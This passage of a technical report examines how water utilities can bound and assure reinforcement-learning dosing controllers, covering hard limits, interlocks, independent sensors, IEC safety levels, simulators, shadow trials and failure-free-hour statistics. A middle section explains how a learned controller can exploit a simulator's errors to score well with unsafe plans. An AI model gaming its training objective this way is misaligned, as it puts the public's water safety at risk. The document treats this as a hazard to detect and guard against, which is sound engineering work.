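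A penalty in the AI's reward discourages it from crossing a limit but does not prevent it from doing so. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) notes that designers of reinforcement learning mostly handle constraints this way in practice. The agent learns to avoid crossing a limit when it expects the penalty to outweigh the gain. If a supplier says "the software respects your limits", a utility should ask whether the software is prevented from crossing them or only penalized for it.

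The first premise is true in most plants, but staff often base the limits on the lowest and highest doses of past years. That range shows what the plant has needed at one time or another, not what it needs today. Staff may also widen a limit because the AI keeps reaching it, even when this is a sign of a fault.

### A wrong dose inside the range

Suppose the permitted dose range is 20 to 60 mg/L and a storm muddies the river. Silt clogs the small pipe that feeds the raw-water turbidity meter, which reads 12 NTU while the river is at 200. The AI works as designed and doses 25 mg/L, but the water needs 50 mg/L.

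The dose is in range and has barely moved, so neither the range limit nor the rate limit has any effect. The third premise fails because the safety of a dose depends on the water. A fixed range is safe only if every dose in it is safe for every kind of water the plant may receive. Suppose clear winter water needs 20 to 30 mg/L and storm water needs 45 to 60 mg/L. No dose is right for both, so no fixed range can satisfy the premise, however narrow it is.

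Ranges on single settings also don't account for how settings combine or how long they last. A low coagulant dose and a high filtration rate may each be acceptable alone but dangerous together. A low chlorine dose may be harmless for ten minutes but harmful if it continues for six hours.

To catch the storm error, the plant needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the clogged pipe.

| Check | What it shows during the storm | When it reveals the error |
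|---|---|---|
| Range and rate limits | 25 mg/L, steady | Never |
| Flow meter on the coagulant line | 25 mg/L delivered as ordered | Never |
| Digital twin using the same turbidity reading | Good water predicted | Never |
| Second raw-water turbidity meter with its own sample pipe | About 200 NTU | Within minutes |
| Streaming current monitor after the mixer | Too little coagulant for the particles present | Within minutes |
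| Turbidity of settled water | Rising | After the water has crossed the basin |
| Turbidity after each filter | Rising | Once particles are passing the filter |

The second raw-water meter would catch this fault most directly. A gap between readings of 12 and 200 NTU doesn't prove which meter is wrong, but it is reason enough to take the AI out of control and call an operator for a jar test. The streaming current monitor measures the electrical charge left on particles after the coagulant goes in, so it can reveal an underdose whatever the cause, including a weak delivery of coagulant.

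The filter meters are the last chance to detect a problem, but they are a poor safeguard on their own. Low turbidity doesn't always mean good *Cryptosporidium* removal, so protection may weaken before the filter readings look bad.

Detecting the error isn't enough if the fallback is to hold the last dose, because the last dose was 25. A plant that gets storms like this needs a prepared storm dose to use until the jar test is finished.

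### A supervisor that predicts the next step

Staff can also set limits on the condition of the plant instead of on the controller's commands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* (Ledesma, 2022) describes a supervisor that enforces such limits, built at Aalborg University in Denmark. The learned controller ran the pumps that fill an elevated tank, and staff would set the lowest and highest acceptable water levels. Before each command took effect, the supervisor used a simple model to predict the level one step ahead. If the predicted level was outside the limits, the supervisor substituted a command that kept it within them.

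In an invented example, a tank has an area of 100 square metres, a level of 1.2 metres and a lower limit of 1.0 metres. Average demand is 80 cubic metres an hour, and each step lasts an hour.

- The AI proposes to pump 50 cubic metres. The predicted level is 1.2 + (50 − 80) ÷ 100 = 0.9 metres, so the supervisor overrules it and pumps 60, which gives exactly 1.0.
- The town happens to use 110 cubic metres that hour. The true level falls to 1.2 + (60 − 110) ÷ 100 = 0.7 metres, and the plant breaks the limit although the supervisor worked as designed.

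Ledesma tested the supervisor in the laboratory on a small physical network of pumps, pipes and a tank. The tank level still crossed the limit because the simple model didn't match the real system. In simulation, the supervisor had instead been overcautious near the limits.

A later version learned to correct its own model and added a safety margin, K × σ, where σ is the uncertainty of the prediction (its standard deviation) and K sets how cautious the supervisor is. In the example, if σ is 0.15 metres and K is 2, the supervisor must keep the predicted level at 1.3 metres or higher. It therefore pumps 90 cubic metres, and the tank ends the hour at 1.0 metres even with the unexpected demand. The drawback is that it pumps 40 cubic metres more than the 50 the AI proposed.

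In the laboratory, this version intervened often during the first three hours, while its model was still poor, and much less afterwards. The level stayed within limits from about the sixth hour. To keep the calculation manageable, the supervisor drops the margin entirely whenever it exceeds half the permitted range. This looks wrong for a real plant, because the model's predictions are least certain at that point, and a waterworks would do better to switch to its fallback.

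A tank is also an easy case because pumping raises the level at once, and Ledesma assumes the pumps are strong enough to correct a bad trend within one step. Coagulant takes hours to show its full effect, so several hours of badly treated water could already be in the basins by the time a one-step prediction revealed trouble. The supervisor would have to predict much further ahead, with wider margins, and in the storm example it would still be relying on the clogged meter.

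### A learned correction on a proven controller

Another approach is to leave a conventional controller in charge and let the learned software make only small corrections. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Park and Kim, 2026) simulates this for a pumped-storage station, which pumps water uphill when electricity is plentiful. The station must draw an agreed average power over each five-minute block. The conventional controller meets that commitment by opening and closing a gate that regulates the flow. To reduce wear, the learned software adjusts only the pump's speed, by at most 4 hertz above or below its normal 50.

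Plant operators know in advance that the worst speed command is 46 or 54 hertz, whatever the software learns. Kwon and colleagues say this makes the worst case certifiable if the base controller alone guarantees the commitment and the correction stays within a bound that the base controller can always absorb.

Their equations allow a rough check of the second condition. Flow is proportional to gate opening times speed. If the speed drops from 50 to 46 hertz, flow falls by 8%, and the gate must open about 8.7% wider to restore it. That is possible only if the gate was less than 92% open, so the condition would fail near full flow. At 70 megawatts, the highest demand in the normal test, the gate would be about 65% open and could easily open that much wider. This would take about 14 seconds, a small part of a five-minute block.

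The first condition looks weaker. In ordinary operation, the base controller alone missed the agreed power by an average of 0.191 megawatts, and adding the learned correction raised the error to 0.300. Under a harsher schedule, the error was 1.164 megawatts without the correction and 1.179 with it. The design therefore bounds the command, but the error in the result depends on how good the base controller is. The correction did reduce an index of wear, by 73% in ordinary operation and 56% under the harsher schedule. All these results come from hour-long simulated runs.

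Adding learned software to a simpler controller provides a guarantee only if both conditions hold. Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, used a similar combination for water tanks and wastewater pH, but they did so to speed up training. They deliberately left the base controller untuned, since it only had to push the process in roughly the right direction while the software learned.

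In coagulation, the base could be the operator's jar-test dose, with the AI free to add or subtract up to 3 mg/L. That would be sensible on an ordinary day, but in the storm, the morning's jar-test dose of 25 mg/L would be wrong by far more than 3 mg/L. A base dose calculated from the clogged turbidity meter's readings would be no better.

### Interlocks and the Spencer overfeed

Interlocks act regardless of the controller's commands. A common one in water treatment lets a chemical pump run only while water is flowing past the dosing point. Another shuts down the chemical pump and the water pumps if the treated water's pH leaves a safe range.

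An accident in Massachusetts in April 2007, which did not involve AI, shows what such protection has to do. CDC's *Descriptions of Selected Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water* reports that treatment lines stayed on a manual setting after routine maintenance, and overnight the plant put too much sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used to raise pH, into the water. An alarm went off at the plant, which had no automatic way to notify staff elsewhere, and staff did not find the problem until early the next morning. An estimated 145 people suffered chemical burns.

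Residents of the town, Spencer, began calling the police at about 6:30 a.m. to report burning and rashes after showering, according to WBUR's *Spencer Water Contaminated* (2007). Officials first described a malfunction, but the CDC account suggests that somebody forgot to change a setting back.

The state regulator later used a fictional accident of the same type to show utilities how to report an emergency. In MassDEP's *Emergency Report Form 1* (2008), an operator leaves a sodium hydroxide pump in manual at the end of the day. The water pumps stop when the storage tank is full, but the chemical pump keeps running. The alarm works, but nobody has connected the autodialler that should phone the operator. In the morning, the first customers to turn on their taps receive water with a pH above 12. A chemical pump running at an ordinary rate can produce an extreme dose in this way because the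 water has stopped moving.

Operating limits on an AI would not have helped in Spencer, because limits on automatic commands have no effect on a pump in manual mode. The protection has to work in both automatic and manual modes. Massachusetts asks for a manual switch that cuts out after an hour at most, or wiring that has the same effect. The protection also has to measure the hazard itself, in this case the pH of the water leaving the plant, rather than the command sent to the pump. Spencer's alarm detected the problem but people were still burned, so the protection must also either act by itself or reach somebody who can.

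In a notice on the day of the accident, Greater Boston's water supplier said it used a different chemical and continuously weighed the amount being fed in (MWRA, 2007). As a backup, it had duplicate pH analysers connected to a control room that was always staffed. Weighing complements pH measurement because a dirty pH probe does not affect the scales.

Many plants would also switch to manual control after staff turned off a learned controller. If the protection exists only in the automatic program, staff lose it just as they take over a process that is already in trouble.

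Shutting down isn't always safe. A town with one source of water needs pressure in its pipes to fight fires and to keep dirty groundwater from seeping in through leaks. Designers must therefore choose a safe response to each hazard. For a caustic overfeed, the safe response may be to stop everything immediately. If one filter is producing cloudy water, it may be to send that filter's water to waste while the other filters and the storage tank supply the town.

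### Independence and common-cause failure

Two protections are independent if the failure of one doesn't make failure of the other more likely. An engineer may multiply their failure probabilities only if they are independent. *Understanding Process Safety Management*, from TURI, a Massachusetts institute that works on toxic chemicals, gives a teaching example of a reactor that would run away once every 40 years if operators were the only safeguard. An interlock that shuts off the feed at high temperature reduces this to once every 400 years, which implies a one in ten chance that the interlock fails when needed.

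A common-cause failure is a single event that disables both protections. If 5% of the faults that start a runaway also disable the interlock, perhaps because the controller and the interlock share a thermometer, the interlock fails in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5% of cases, and a runaway happens about once every 280 years. With the shared thermometer, an interlock ten times as reliable gives one runaway in about 670 years, rather than the one in 4,000 years expected if the failures were independent. Past a certain point, separating the two protections prevents more runaways than improving either one.

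In a water plant with a learned controller, the likeliest common causes are fairly mundane:

- **Sensors.** The AI, the supervisor and the digital twin may all take turbidity from one instrument. Two instruments may also share a sample pipe, or a technician may calibrate both with the same bad solution.
- **Networks and power.** If the interlock sends its shutdown signal over the network that the AI uses, one failed switch can stop both.
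- **Vendors.** A company that supplies both the controller and the software that checks it may build the same mistaken assumption into each, or break both with one update.
- **Intrusion.** Someone who breaks into the control network may be able to change the AI's inputs, its limits and the alarms together. A hard-wired interlock that nobody can reprogram remotely is much harder to defeat in this way.

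Counting protections is a poor way to judge whether they are independent. New Hampshire requires at least two methods of preventing an overfeed wherever a plant adds a chemical continuously, according to the New Hampshire Department of Environmental Services' *Safety Criteria for Chemical Additive(s) Proposal*. That is a good rule, but if both methods run through the same PLC, a single fault there could disable both.

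Protection can also fail long before it is needed. WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation* reports an overfeed of potassium hydroxide in Oxford, Massachusetts, in June 2021. A valve malfunctioned, and the pH probe that should have raised the alarm and stopped the pumps also failed. The company learned of the problem from a customer whose shower water felt slippery. The pH was 10 in parts of the system and 11 at one location, compared with a normal range of 7 to 7.5.

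Regular testing limits how long a failure can stay hidden. If a probe fails on average once in ten years and staff test it once a year, a failed probe goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the plant is unprotected about 5% of the time. Testing every three months, as MassDEP recommends in its fictional report, cuts this to 1.25%.

### Control functions and safety functions

Engineers in other industries deal with these problems by separating control from safety. A control function keeps the process running well, and a safety function prevents or limits harm. Choosing the coagulant dose is normally a control function. Stopping the plant at high pH and diverting cloudy filter water to waste are safety functions.

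The international standard IEC 61508 sets out how to build safety functions in electrical and programmable systems generally, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Under both, engineers first work out how much a hazard needs reducing, then give the safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that work continuously or often, the level corresponds to a rate of dangerous failures per hour. For functions needed no more than once a year, it corresponds to the chance of failure when needed.

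| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

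The interlock in the reactor example, which fails one time in ten, is at the very bottom of SIL 1. To meet a level, developers must achieve the required failure rate and also follow a disciplined process of specification, review and testing, because software mistakes don't occur at random the way failures from worn-out relays do.

Under IEC 61511, a plant must assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless the system itself meets the standard. This rule would normally apply to a learned controller that sets doses. However good the controller's record, the plant must assume in its safety calculation that the controller will sometimes fail dangerously and that something else will deal with the failure.

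Putting a learned model inside a safety function is much harder. Engineers can estimate how often a relay sticks from the records of thousands of relays, but nobody has comparable figures for a neural network operating during a flood unlike any in its training data. The rates in the table are also far too low for a pilot to demonstrate. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

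ISO and IEC addressed the subject more fully in TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024. It classifies AI partly by whether the AI is part of a safety function, only helps engineers develop one, or is outside the function but can still affect it. It also classifies the technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it. They may cover simple models. For others, developers need additional methods to show that the system has the right properties, and for the hardest cases no adequate set of methods is known. TR 5469 also discusses having a conventional system supervise the AI or stand by to replace it.

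The category for AI outside the safety function matters most to water utilities. A controller can make a plant less safe without altering the interlock, by causing the interlock to act more often. Suppose an interlock fails one time in 100. If the plant needs it once in ten years, an accident happens once in 1,000 years on average. If an AI cuts costs by running the process closer to its operating limits, and the plant then needs the interlock every year, an accident happens once in 100 years on average. Staff should therefore count how often the interlocks act before and after they install the AI.

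TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC began drafting a technical specification, TS 22440, to go further, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025, so a utility citing it in a contract should check its current status and name the exact version.

### What tight limits cost

People who build and run these systems fairly object that limits tight enough to be reassuring remove much of the benefit. Suppose operators have been dosing at 30 mg/L, but the river clears and 22 mg/L would now be enough. If staff let the AI change the dose by only 10% either way, it can go down to 27 mg/L, saving 3 mg/L out of a possible 8.

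Tight limits can also make the plant less safe. In the storm, the same 10% rule would hold the dose at 33 mg/L when the water needed 50, even with a perfect turbidity meter. A rate limit of 5 mg/L per hour would stretch the rise from 25 to 50 over five hours. Staff can ease this problem by letting the dose rise faster than it falls, since too much coagulant for a few hours is usually less dangerous than too little.

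The best-known example of this trade-off is the cooling of Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how DeepMind's software moved from advising operators in 2016 to controlling the cooling itself. Every five minutes, the software read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the one that used the least energy within its safety constraints. It discarded actions that it rated as uncertain. The software ran in the cloud, and the local control system checked each instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the AI broke a constraint, the plant switched smoothly to conventional rules. Operators could also make that switch at any time.

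The company kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data. So limits needn't remove most of the benefit. But mistakes are less serious in cooling than in water treatment, because temperature sensors detect them fairly soon and they usually harm servers rather than people. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often the safeguards had to act or whether the local check used different sensors from the AI.

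A water plant usually does better to spend money on independent measurement and then allow the AI wider limits. With a second turbidity meter, a streaming current monitor and a reliable way to divert substandard filtered water, staff have good reason to let the AI raise the dose to 50 mg/L in a storm and lower it to 22 mg/L when the river clears. An average K-water plant's annual savings on chemicals should cover a second turbidity meter several times over.

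## Evidence of safety before the AI is given control

Independent protection lets a plant withstand some wrong doses, but each wrong dose is another chance for that protection to fail. Before handing over control, a utility therefore needs some idea of how often the AI will get the dose wrong, and in what conditions. Engineers can easily produce some of this evidence from old records. The most convincing evidence comes only from running the real plant, and it builds up much more slowly than people tend to expect.

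### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. It starts with one top claim and breaks it into smaller, testable claims. Suppose a utility wants its AI to set coagulant doses between 20 and 60 mg/L. The top claim could be that, at this plant, with this version of the software and an operator on call, a wrong dose will let poorly treated water past the filters no more than once in ten years.

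| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw-water turbidity meter clogs in a storm and the AI underdoses | The plant switches to its storm dose before underdosed water reaches the filters | Staff block the meter's sample pipe on purpose and time the response | The second meter still works |
| The river changes in a way the training data never covered | The PLC removes the AI when readings leave the tested range | Replays of old floods, pilot runs with muddied water | Dangerous water gives unusual readings |
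| The AI trims the dose too far in clear water | The AI's doses remove particles as well as the operators' doses did | Jar tests of both doses, particle counts after the filters | Jar tests match the full-scale plant |
| The AI's computer freezes | The PLC switches to the fallback within a minute | Staff unplug the computer at several different doses | The fallback dose suits the day's water |

The assumption that dangerous water gives unusual readings is probably the most likely to fail. Two rivers can match in turbidity, pH and temperature and still need different doses, because their particles or organic matter differ in ways that the plant's instruments don't measure. A single river can also change in these ways after an algal bloom or a forest fire upstream. The utility therefore needs a way to detect when this assumption fails. One option is a weekly jar test, with a rule that staff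 take over dosing from the AI if its dose differs from the jar-test dose by more than 20%.

### Where the list of hazards comes from

The four sub-claims support the top claim only if the table lists every serious hazard. Engineers usually draw up the list with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of operators, engineers and maintenance staff goes through the plant section by section and combines guide words, such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse* and *late*, with each quantity that matters there. For each combination, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it.

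On the coagulant line, "less coagulant" could come from a worn pump, a delivery of diluted coagulant, a clogged turbidity meter or an AI whose reward favours cheap doses. "Late coagulant" could come from an AI that recalculates the dose every hour when the river turns muddy in twenty minutes.

A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from commands instead of flows. The team asks when it would be dangerous for the controller to give a command, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, continue it too long or stop it too soon. This suits learned controllers because they can cause harm even when all the equipment works. For example, cutting the coagulant dose is harmless on most days but could be dangerous in the hours after staff restart a drained settling tank.

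Neither method proves that a list is complete. At North Battleford, a team would have needed somebody who knew that the old sludge helped the tank restart. That is a good reason to have experienced operators on the team, including some who distrust the AI.

### Replaying past logs

The cheapest test is a replay, in which developers feed old sensor readings to the AI and record the doses it chooses. They can cover several years of readings, including every flood on record, in an afternoon. A replay can reveal software that crashes when a sensor drops out, mistakes a backwash for production or chooses a dose of 169 mg/L in a storm. Developers should run it on years kept out of the training data, since otherwise the AI may only be reproducing what it was trained on.

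A replay can't show what would have happened at a dose nobody tried. Suppose the river was at 200 NTU, operators dosed 50 mg/L, and the settled water came out at 1.5 NTU. Given the same readings, the AI chooses 40 mg/L. The lower dose might have produced equally good water for less money, or it might have let particles through to the filters, and the log contains no evidence either way.

The log may contain many other days at 40 mg/L, but the river was at about 120 NTU on those days, because operators match the dose to the water. As a result, settled water also tends to be cloudier on days with high doses than on days with low ones, and a program that only detects patterns could wrongly identify coagulant as the cause. Developers can correct for the river's turbidity only if similar water sometimes received different doses, and they can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded, such as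 a phone call from a plant upstream.

### Simulators and digital twins

In principle, a simulator fills this gap, because it can calculate the effect of any dose. Some simulators use equations from chemistry and biology. Others learn from the plant's logs and can reproduce the same misleading patterns.

*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) describes one of the better learned simulators, built from two years of records from the Avedøre wastewater plant near Copenhagen. Across 1,000 time steps, more than a day of operation, its errors were 40–46% smaller than those of the closest established method. For hypothetical changes to the oxygen setpoint, the simulator predicted more ammonium when operators raised the setpoint and less when they lowered it, in both test periods.

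An engineer would normally expect the opposite, because bacteria need oxygen to remove ammonium. Simethy and colleagues suggest that the plant's switching between aerated and unaerated phases may complicate the relationship, and they warn that the responses are "learned associations, not causal guarantees". A simpler possible explanation is that the plant usually gets more air when ammonium is high, so the two rise together in the logs. In either case, an AI that trained in this simulator to reduce ammonium would learn to cut the air supply. The simulator's accurate forecasts wouldn't prevent this, because they only show that it predicts the plant well under its usual control.

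*Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026), a follow-up paper, checked a learned simulator against a mechanistic one, a standard computer model of a wastewater plant built from biological equations. The test set included 27 plans for running the plant with less oxygen. According to the mechanistic model, 17 of them would produce too much nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, but the learned simulator classified 15 of those 17 as safe. The unsafe plans were also more tempting because their energy savings reached about 7%, compared with a median of 2.4% for the safe plans.

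Any AI trained on a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. The AI searches for the plan with the best score, and a plan can score well either because it is good or because the simulator is wrong about it. The harder the AI searches, the more plans it will find that score well because of the simulator's errors.

Simethy and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. Their program splits each simulated run at the moments when the plan changes a setting, recalculates the pieces, and rejects the plan if the split and whole runs differ on whether it stays within the limit. In one example, the whole run peaked at 0.0426, under the limit of 0.0465, while the split run reached 0.0549. The mechanistic model gave 0.0599, so the rejection was right. Across a larger set, the check caught 93 of 187 wrong approvals and blocked only 16 of 653 correct ones. When the simulated period was 50%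 longer, it caught none of 194 wrong approvals. A utility could use such a check to discard bad plans, but passing it is weak evidence that a plan is safe.

Plants already use the jar test as a physical simulation of coagulation. If the AI would have used 40 mg/L of coagulant where operators used 50 mg/L, staff can try both doses on the same river water. The result applies only to the water they can collect that day, but it provides evidence about a dose the plant never used.

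### Pilot plants

A pilot plant runs continuously on real water, so engineers can also test what happens over days. The team at Drayton Valley built a small plant to run on the town's own source water and deliberately fouled its filters (Davidson, 2021, *Artificial intelligence provides sustainable solutions for clean drinking water in rural community*). Adam White, one of the researchers, said that safety and regulatory concerns would rule out such experiments on a real plant. A team can also withhold coagulant from a pilot plant, feed the AI a false turbidity signal or stir mud into the intake, and then discard the water.

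Results from a pilot may not hold in the main plant, because water mixes differently in a small tank and an AI that works well with the pilot's short delays may overshoot when delays are longer. The pilot also won't reveal a mistake in the wiring or programming that connects the AI to the main plant. It is most useful for testing how the AI and its protections respond to faults, and least reliable for determining the exact size of a safe dose.

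### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the AI receives live data from the full-scale plant and records what it would do, while people or the old controls still run the process. This tests the real sensors, network and software together, under current water conditions, without risk to customers. Staff can see how often the AI would hit its operating limits, how it responds when somebody has just cleaned a probe, and where its decisions differ from those of experienced operators.

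The weakness of a trial in which the AI only recommends doses is that its recommendations never affect the water. Suppose the software recommends cutting the dose by 1 mg/L whenever the settled water is clear. Operators are dosing 30 mg/L and the water is clear, so the AI recommends 29. An hour later the water is still clear, because operators are still dosing 30, and the AI recommends 29 again. After a month of this, its advice looks cautious. If the same AI controlled the dose, it would go from 30 to 29, then 28, then 27. Because the water takes hours to respond, the dose could fall well below the safe level before any reading changed.

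Comparing the AI's doses with the operators' is also inconclusive. If both choose 30 mg/L on a calm day, that is little evidence of how well the AI would dose during a flood. If they disagree, the AI may be wrong or the operators may be adding a generous margin. Jar tests are most useful at this stage, and a utility should run one whenever the two doses differ by more than an agreed amount.

### Limited and full authority

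The next step is to let the AI set the dose within a narrow band, on day shifts, with staff watching. Its doses now affect the water it later measures, so any tendency to overshoot or to let the dose creep downwards should appear. Engineers can also add small planned changes, for example by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to add an extra 2 mg/L of coagulant that day. Comparing days with and without the extra coagulant then shows its effect, because the choice of days doesn't depend on the condition of the river.

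A trial like this can't show how the AI behaves at night, in a flood or outside the band. It can also make the AI look safer than it is if operators correct a bad dose and nobody writes it down. The utility should record every intervention and decide afterwards, with a jar test where possible, whether the AI's dose would have caused harm.

A utility can directly measure how often the AI fails in ordinary service only after giving it full authority. By then, customers are drinking water treated under the AI's control, so the earlier stages are meant to find as many failures as possible while they are still harmless.

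### Methods written for learned systems

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, provides ready-made argument patterns for assurance cases and a process for collecting the evidence while developers build the software. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, model training, verification and deployment. For coagulant dosing, a safety requirement might be that the AI never sets the dose below 80% of the jar-test dose. Developers would then have to show that the training data include enough floods for the model to learn this, and test the model on floods not included in those data.

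AMLAS suits a model trained on a fixed set of data better than one that learns by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, using a delivery vehicle as the example. One difficulty is that the data and training stages overlap, because the reward influences what the agent tries and therefore what data it collects. An agent rewarded for saving coagulant will spend most of its time at low doses, so it may learn little about the high doses that a storm requires. The paper left testing on a physical robot to future work.

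Japan has official guidance for process plants, the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, which brings together the ministries responsible for petroleum and chemical sites, published the second edition in 2021. One plant owner told the council that, without a proper assessment of reliability, it would leave only unimportant equipment to AI, and added that such equipment may not need maintenance anyway.

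The guidelines separate risk avoidance, where a single mistake matters, from performance, where the average matters. For risk avoidance, a company looks up the worst harm that a mistake could cause and how easily a person could prevent it. This is a simplified version of the council's table:

| Worst harm from a mistake | AI's output takes effect directly | A person confirms it first | AI only adds information |
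|---|---|---|---|
| Death or a very large number of casualties | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injuries or a large number of casualties | Full assessment | Full assessment | Level 0.2 |
| Trivial injury | Full assessment | Level 0.2 | Level 0.1 |
| No injury | Level 0 | Level 0 | Level 0 |

The levels determine how strict the requirements for data, testing and upkeep are. "Full assessment" means working out safety integrity levels (SILs) for the protective systems as a whole. The council forbids giving a learned component any function above SIL 1. The company may skip the full assessment if a HAZOP has already found that the AI neither causes a dangerous scenario nor helps one spread.

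A utility could borrow the guidelines, although they weren't written for waterworks. An outbreak like the one at North Battleford belongs in the top row, where even advisory software needs the full assessment. The utility can choose a lower row if protection independent of the AI would limit the harm, so it has a strong reason to install that second turbidity meter.

The council's guidelines also require developers to test a reinforcement learning agent before start-up, rather than switch on an untrained one and let it improve on the job, and to verify any simulator thoroughly. The Danish results suggest that thorough verification takes more than checking that the simulator forecasts last year's data well.

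### Yokogawa's controller at ENEOS Materials

One of the council's worked examples later became the best-documented case of reinforcement learning in a chemical plant. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, developed the software with a university. JSR, whose rubber business is now ENEOS Materials, tried it at a plant in Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional control hadn't managed to keep the liquid level in one distillation column steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, so operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes.

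Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* and the companies' own announcements describe these steps:

1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the AI in it.
2. They reviewed the AI's actions and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour or the energy saving was unclear. The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) adds that the test data came from the past year of real operation.
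3. For six months, operators read the AI's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.
4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI controlled the valves by itself for 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any substandard product.
5. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in all. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable control while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and 40% less steam than under manual control. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the system.

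By 2026 the AI had run for more than four years, and the company had attributed no problems to it. Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks stayed in place throughout, and operators could switch the AI off. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

The most instructive evidence comes from the six months when operators typed in the AI's recommendations. It is better evidence than shadow mode would have given, because the column responded to the AI's choices. But operators entered only the recommendations they accepted. The rejected ones might have included dangerous ones, and the companies haven't published how many were rejected or why.

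The record is impressive, but all of it comes from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The problem is also easier in some respects than water treatment. Most mistakes show up quickly in a column that needs attention every 15 minutes, and a rubber company can test its product before shipping it, whereas a waterworks can't hold back every tank until a laboratory has looked for *Cryptosporidium*.

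### How many clean hours are enough

Suppose that dangerous failures happen at random at a steady rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

If λn = 3, this chance is about 5%. So after n hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. The rule can make the AI look safer than it is, because it assumes that conditions stay the same and that somebody would notice every failure.

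| Running time without a failure | Rates that the record excludes |
|---|---|
| 840 hours (the first ENEOS test) | Above one failure in 12 days |
| 4,380 hours (six months) | Above one failure in two months |
| 4 years | Above one failure in 16 months |
| 30 years | Above one failure in ten years |

Some regulators ask for a six-month demonstration period, but an AI that endangered the town once every two months on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure. To support the top claim of no more than one failure in ten years, the utility would need about 30 failure-free years at one plant, or about 47 years if a single failure occurred.

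The 3/n rule leaves out what engineers learned before the trial, including from replays and pilot results. With good earlier evidence, a shorter trial can justify the same confidence. But that evidence has to be about dangerous failures, and good results from a simulator that nobody had checked against the plant wouldn't count.

Combining operating time from several plants could shorten the wait for evidence. If all 43 plants in K-water's programme ran the same AI without a failure, they would accumulate 30 plant-years in just over eight months. The calculation relies on three assumptions, none of which is safe to take for granted: every plant has the same failure rate, failures at different plants are unrelated, and the AI was actually in control for all those hours.

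Suppose 40 of the plants draw on calm reservoirs and three on rivers that flood quickly. Failure is most likely at the river plants, but in eight months they contribute only about two plant-years of operation. That record alone rules out only failure rates above about one per plant every eight months. One typhoon could also strain a dozen plants on the same night, and one bad update could affect all 43.

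Pooled experience is good evidence about faults in the shared software, but it doesn't reliably show how the software will handle a particular river. The Liaison Council similarly asks companies to assess each plant separately.

### Spring runoff and other rare conditions

A low average failure rate over a long trial can also hide a high rate in one season. Suppose spring runoff lasts three weeks a year. A six-month trial that starts in July includes none of it. A trial that covers one spring includes 504 hours of runoff, and if no failures occur in those hours, the 3/n rule excludes only rates above one failure a week during runoff. Even this limit is too favourable, because 504 hours of one flood are much less informative than 504 hours spread over many floods.

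It is more honest to count each spring as one test. To be 95% confident that fewer than one spring in ten will go wrong, the utility would need 29 springs in a row without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05. Simethy and colleagues, who are unusually open about this problem, report that their method made no unsafe choices in one set of three test cases and point out that this result excludes only unsafe rates above about 70%.

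Utilities will not wait 29 years for this evidence, so they have to get it in other ways. They can test the AI on records of every past flood, add sediment to the water at a pilot plant, and schedule the trial to include the runoff season. They can also withhold control from the AI in conditions that nobody has tested, and extend its authority one season at a time.

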